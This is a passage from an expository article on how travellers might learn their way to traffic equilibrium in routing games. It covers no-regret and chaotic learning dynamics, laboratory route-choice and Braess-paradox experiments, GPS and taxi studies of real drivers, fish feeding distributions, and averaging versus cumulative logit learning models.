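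This alternation is regular, but Piliouras and colleagues find chaos on a different pair of roads, with a simpler rule that lowers the load on Route 1 each day by its cost minus Route 2's. Route 2 always costs 2/3. Route 1 costs 2x/3 at load x up to 0.7, and then its cost rises with a slope of 5. The equilibrium load is 0.74, but a load of 0.1 becomes 0.7 the next day, then 0.9, then 0.1 again. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous rule on an interval with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which the loads never settle into any cycle. Over the three days the two roads cost the same on average, but the average load is 0.57, so here even the average flow is wrong. Averaging best responses with shrinking steps would converge to 0.74.

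These results appear to contradict *Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010), which proves that if a continuum of travellers all learn without regret, then on most days the flow costs little more than the lowest-cost routes available that day. A traveller's regret is their total cost so far minus the total cost of the single route that would have been best over the same days. A learning rule has no regret if the average regret per day goes to zero. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves that the average flow converges for a version of regret that discounts some days.

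Because the potential is convex, on any day it exceeds its minimum by at most what travellers would have saved, at that day's costs, by using the equilibrium flow. Averaged over many days, that saving cannot exceed the average regret. If the average regret tends to zero, the potential must therefore be close to its minimum on most days, and the average flow must be close to equilibrium. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) notes that the daily flow need not converge, because occasional days far from equilibrium can keep recurring.

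Large fixed steps violate the assumption. In the two-route example with ε = 0.1, a traveller who stayed on either road would need 40 minutes on average, so the regret stays at 8.5 minutes a day. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) shows that, for two roads with straight-line costs, the average flow converges to the equilibrium even when the daily flow is chaotic, while the average regret is proportional to the mean squared distance between the daily flow and the equilibrium. The average flow can therefore be correct despite large daily losses, and detecting these losses requires measuring the regret or the excess cost on each day.

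Piliouras and colleagues argue that no regret is too strong an assumption. To keep regret small compared with the equilibrium cost, travellers must adjust their step size to the highest delay possible anywhere, which they cannot know. With a fixed ε and p = 4, doubling the number of travellers multiplies a by 16, which can make a stable road system unstable. Their argument depends on which step sizes are plausible, which the theorem does not settle. The theorem also assumes that all travellers learn the cost of both roads every day and react at the same time with the same strength.

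Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, show that a rule of the same kind can reach a Wardrop equilibrium from any start, under mild conditions on its two parameters. Their travellers also make logit choices based on accumulated costs. One parameter sets how much each new day counts relative to earlier ones, and the other sets how strongly people respond to cost differences. They also trace the idea of shrinking steps to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, who suspected that traffic would settle if the fraction of travellers looking for a better route declined over time.

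## Do real people reach such an equilibrium?

In laboratory experiments, people on average divide among routes almost exactly as they would at equilibrium, but the division keeps changing from round to round. On real roads, most drivers do not take the fastest route, though most lose only a few minutes as a result.

### Two roads and two hundred rounds

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, tested a game similar to the two-route example. In each session, eighteen students chose 200 times between a main road that takes 6 + 2x minutes and a side road that takes 12 + 3x, where x is the number of players on the road. They earned more money for shorter trips. With 12 players on the main road and 6 on the side road, both roads take 30 minutes, and a player who switched would need 32 or 33, so this split is both a Nash and a Wardrop equilibrium.

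The experiment had twelve sessions. In six of them, players learned only their own travel time after each round, and the side road had 5.98 players on average. In the other six, they also learned the travel time on the other road, and the average was 6.06. Every session's average was within 0.17 of 6.

Individual rounds were much further from equilibrium. The number of players on the side road typically varied by 1.5 to 1.9, and the swings continued to the end of every session. Each extra player on the side road opens a gap of five minutes between the roads, so in a typical round one road was eight or nine minutes slower than the other. On average, though, the swings added only about 0.8 minutes per trip. When the side road has six players on average, total travel time is 540 minutes plus five times the variance of that number.

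Selten and colleagues describe the players' behaviour as fluctuation around the equilibrium without randomising. They reject the equilibrium in which everyone takes the main road with probability 0.68, because it puts an average of only 5.7 players on the side road and implies 72% more road changes than the players made. Any six of the eighteen players can be the ones on the side road, which gives 18,564 equilibria without randomising. They suggest that the difficulty of coordinating on one of these may keep players changing roads.

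On average, between four and five players changed roads each round, and in every session those who changed more often tended to earn less. About 44% of the players mostly switched after a bad trip and stayed after a good one. Another 14% did the reverse, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto the road that had just been quick. The rest followed neither pattern clearly. Telling players the time on both roads reduced the swings only slightly.

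### Braess's network with paid players

Braess's paradox is a harder test, because players have to settle into an equilibrium that makes them all worse off. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, found that players do reach it. Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, summarise the first of that study's two experiments. Eighteen players chose between two routes, each made up of a stretch with a fixed cost of 210 and a stretch that cost each player 10 times the number of players on it. At equilibrium they divide evenly between the routes, and each has a total cost of 300. A free shortcut then linked the two congestible stretches. At the new equilibrium everyone takes the shortcut, and each has a total cost of 360.

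Players made 40 choices on each network. Some started with the shortcut and others without it, but the order made no difference. On the network with the shortcut, average choices slowly approached the equilibrium, even though this sharply reduced the players' earnings. The variation from round to round shrank very slowly.

In that network the shortcut is the best choice whatever the others do, so a player only has to notice it. Gisches and Rapoport's own network is less transparent. It has four routes, each with one stretch that always costs 130 and one whose cost rises with traffic. The rising cost is 20 per user on two of these stretches (the steep ones) and 10 per user on the other two (the gentle ones). Two free links create two new routes, one through both steep stretches and one through both gentle ones. Ten groups of 18 students played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without.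 After each round, half the groups saw everybody's choices and the other half saw only the traffic on their own route. The table gives averages for the last ten rounds on each network.

| | Equilibrium | Groups that saw everything | Groups that saw their own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the links** | | | |
| Players on the two steep routes | 6 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Players on the two gentle routes | 12 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
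| Cost per trip | 190 | 199 | 195 |
| **With the links** | | | |
| Players on the new steep route | 6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Players on the new gentle route | 12 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Players on the four old routes | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Cost per trip | 240 | 236 | 235 |

The extra roads raised the average cost of a trip by almost a fifth. Groups were at the equilibrium split almost from the start without these roads, but were still moving towards it after 60 rounds with them. Players who had full information earned less on both networks than those who had less. On the network with the extra roads, they also abandoned the old routes faster, and abandoning those routes makes everyone worse off.

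These averages hide large differences between players. In one typical group, one player never changed route on either network, while four others changed in almost every round. Gisches and Rapoport find it surprising that groups with such mixed behavior came so close to equilibrium.

*An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* reports a similar result. Equilibrium theory predicts that, on certain networks, giving drivers traffic information during their trip raises total travel costs. Twelve groups of 12 people played the game, and the paradox appeared in 11 of the groups.

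Gisches and Rapoport found mostly anecdotal evidence of Braess's paradox on real roads, such as a remark that major road improvements in the centre of Stuttgart had failed to bring the expected benefits. Laboratory players also have an easier task than drivers, because the number of travellers and the cost of each road never change.

### Drivers and students on real roads

Zhu and Levinson (2015) tested Wardrop's first criterion directly in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* They followed residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul for up to 13 weeks with satellite trackers in their cars, and used the cars' speeds to estimate the fastest route for each trip. Only 34% of all trips followed that route exactly, and many of these were short trips with no real alternative. Among journeys to and from work, the share was 13.5%. Counting routes that differed from the fastest one by up to a tenth raised the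 shares to 40% and 21.7%.

These shares are a less reliable measure of equilibrium than they seem. When thirty of the fifty travellers take Route A and twenty take Route B, all of them are on a fastest route. But a program that returns a single fastest route would count only 60% or 40% of the travellers as using it, depending on the route. Lost time is a better measure because it is zero at a Wardrop equilibrium, whichever route the program returns.

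By that measure the drivers did better. About half of the trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. That is still some way from equilibrium, since five minutes is about a fifth of the area's average commute, and some 30% of commuting trips took at least 20% longer than necessary. Some of the extra time may not be due to mistakes. Zhu and Levinson mention drivers who drop off a child, stop briefly for coffee or prefer another road, and tracking data don't distinguish them from drivers who chose badly.

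Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018) did a similar comparison in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, using taxi trips on one weekday in Shenzhen, China. They found that 28% of trips exactly followed the fastest route at the actual travel times. The same share followed the route that would be fastest on empty roads, and 18% followed the route that would be best for traffic as a whole. The total numbers of trips through each junction were much closer to the equilibrium pattern than the individual routes were.

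The test amounts to one more step of the iteration that computes an equilibrium, with the observed traffic as the current flow. Like that step, it assigns each trip a single fastest route, so some of the mismatch in individual routes comes from the test itself. The taxi drivers are also professionals and probably know the city better than most drivers.

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) compared travellers in Singapore with each other instead of with a computed route. Thousands of school students carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. The analysis covers the morning trips of 15,875 students. Monnot and colleagues grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left for the same school within the same 20 minutes, and used the same mode of transport, either car or public transport. At equilibrium, students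 in the same group should take about the same time to get to school.

Students who were not the fastest in their group took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, and about 6 minutes longer on average. The average trip took around 29 minutes. About 5% lost more than 22 minutes. This measure has two biases in opposite directions. It exaggerates the loss because the fastest student may have been lucky with a bus or lived a little closer, and it understates the loss when nobody in the group used a faster route that existed.

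The students' choices were much steadier than the laboratory players'. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94% also kept to the same route. Monnot and colleagues take this as a sign that the traffic has settled, though people may also repeat a route out of habit without knowing whether it is the best. They also found that in about half of the groups that appeared on more than one day, the same student was always the fastest. This is weaker evidence of stability, because most groups were very small, and with two students and two days this would happen half the time by chance.

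They also estimated how much travel time is wasted. Recorded trips took 1.34 times as long as the same trips would take without traffic or waiting. No arrangement of the traffic could beat those ideal times, so actual travel time is at most 1.34 times that of the best possible arrangement. This bound is well below the worst case of 2.15 for roads whose travel time rises with the fourth power of the load. For cars alone, the bound was 1.86, which leaves room for considerable waste. An earlier paper, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), put the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. A low ratio would not prove that the traffic is at equilibrium, since a central planner would produce one too.

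### Fish at two feeding sites

The ideal free distribution makes the same prediction for animals choosing where to feed. In 1979 the biologist Manfred Milinski put six sticklebacks in a tank and dropped water fleas into both ends. One end got food five times as fast as the other in one experiment, and twice as fast in another. The fish soon divided roughly in proportion to the food, so fish at both ends got about the same amount on average.

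The average hides differences between individuals here too. Later experiments showed that some sticklebacks compete better than others and eat more at the same site. In 1993 Kennedy and Gray reviewed feeding experiments with many species and found that the animals usually spread too evenly, with too many at the poorer site. The logit model of drivers who misjudge travel times has the same bias, because their errors push the split towards equal numbers.

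### Averaging or adding up past journeys

None of these travellers could compute an equilibrium, so if they come close to one, they must do so by learning. Two models of this learning differ in a single term. In both, travellers remember a value v for each route and update it every day with that day's travel time c. They then choose routes by the logit rule, with v in place of the current travel time and r as their sensitivity to differences in v.

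averaging: new v = (1 − η) · old v + η · c
adding up: new v = old v + η · c

The weight η determines how much the latest day counts, and it may change over time. Joel Horowitz studied the averaging model in 1984, and Li and colleagues proposed the cumulative model.

Once traffic settles in the averaging model, travellers remember each route's actual travel time. If both roads took 40 minutes, they would divide 25 and 25, which is not the Wardrop equilibrium. The model therefore settles at the stochastic user equilibrium, where the times stay unequal.

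In the cumulative model, the remembered difference between the two roads keeps changing as long as their travel times differ, so it can settle only when the times are equal. Travellers still remember the difference that built up before then. With 30 travellers on Route A, 20 on Route B and r = 0.1 per minute, they remember Route B as about four minutes worse, so more of them choose Route A, although both roads now take 40 minutes. If a route stays slower than the others, its remembered disadvantage grows every day until nobody uses it, whereas under averaging some people would always use it.

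The conditions for convergence are as follows.

- **Averaging.** Horowitz proved convergence for two routes if the weights eventually become small enough but still add up to infinity. Costs must be monotone with limited slopes, and travellers must make some errors. As r grows and the errors shrink, the largest weight that is still safe shrinks to zero, so the model cannot reach the Wardrop equilibrium simply by making travellers more accurate.
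- **Adding up.** Li and colleagues require smooth, monotone costs, and roads that slow each other must not do so too unequally. The weights must either shrink to zero while adding up to infinity, or stay constant at less than 1/(2rL), where L measures how steeply travel times react when travellers change routes.

In the two-route example L is 50 minutes, so the theorem covers a constant weight if r · η is below 1/100 per minute. The equilibrium becomes unstable at a much higher value, 1/12. L grows with the number of travellers, and *The route to chaos in routing games* shows that with a fixed step, rising demand makes the traffic alternate between two states, then cycle through more and more states, and finally become chaotic.

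The averaging model can also reach the Wardrop equilibrium if the weight on day t is 1/(t + 1) and r grows in proportion to t + 1, because it then makes exactly the same choices as the cumulative model. Li and colleagues see no reason why travellers would coordinate the weight and r in this way. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the weight. On a network with four links, the model with the exact weight came extremely close to equilibrium in under a month of simulated days. When they changed the exponent of the weight from 1 to 0.99 or 1.01, the model was still far from that accuracy after 100,000 days.

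Li and colleagues tested their model only on a computer and write that it still needs empirical work. Experiments with real people give some indirect evidence. In the game of Selten and colleagues, averaging with r = 0.1 per minute predicts 6.9 players on the side road, but the average over the twelve sessions was 6.02. Averaging would predict 6.1 only if the players' typical errors were as small as about a minute on a 30-minute trip. The cumulative model predicts 6 for any r. Selten and colleagues also reproduced their main results with a learning rule that adds up past payoffs, although it is not a logit rule and credits only the option a player chose.

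Individual behaviour fits neither model well. Both assume that travellers choose afresh every day. With a third of the players on the side road, that implies eight road changes per round, but Selten and colleagues counted fewer than five. The assumption also fits poorly with the Singapore students, 94% of whom kept to their route. Li and colleagues can explain part of this by letting people differ. In one simulation, they mixed four groups with r ranging from 0.01 to 10. The loads on the links were the same as with identical travellers, but the most responsive group used only two of the four routes, while the least responsive used all four almost equally.

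The models' predictions would differ more after a sudden improvement to a neglected road. Suppose Route C has taken 60 minutes for 100 days while the other roads took 40, and roadworks then cut it to 20. With a constant weight, the cumulative model needs about another 100 days before travellers remember Route C as equal to the others, while the averaging model with a weight of one tenth needs seven.
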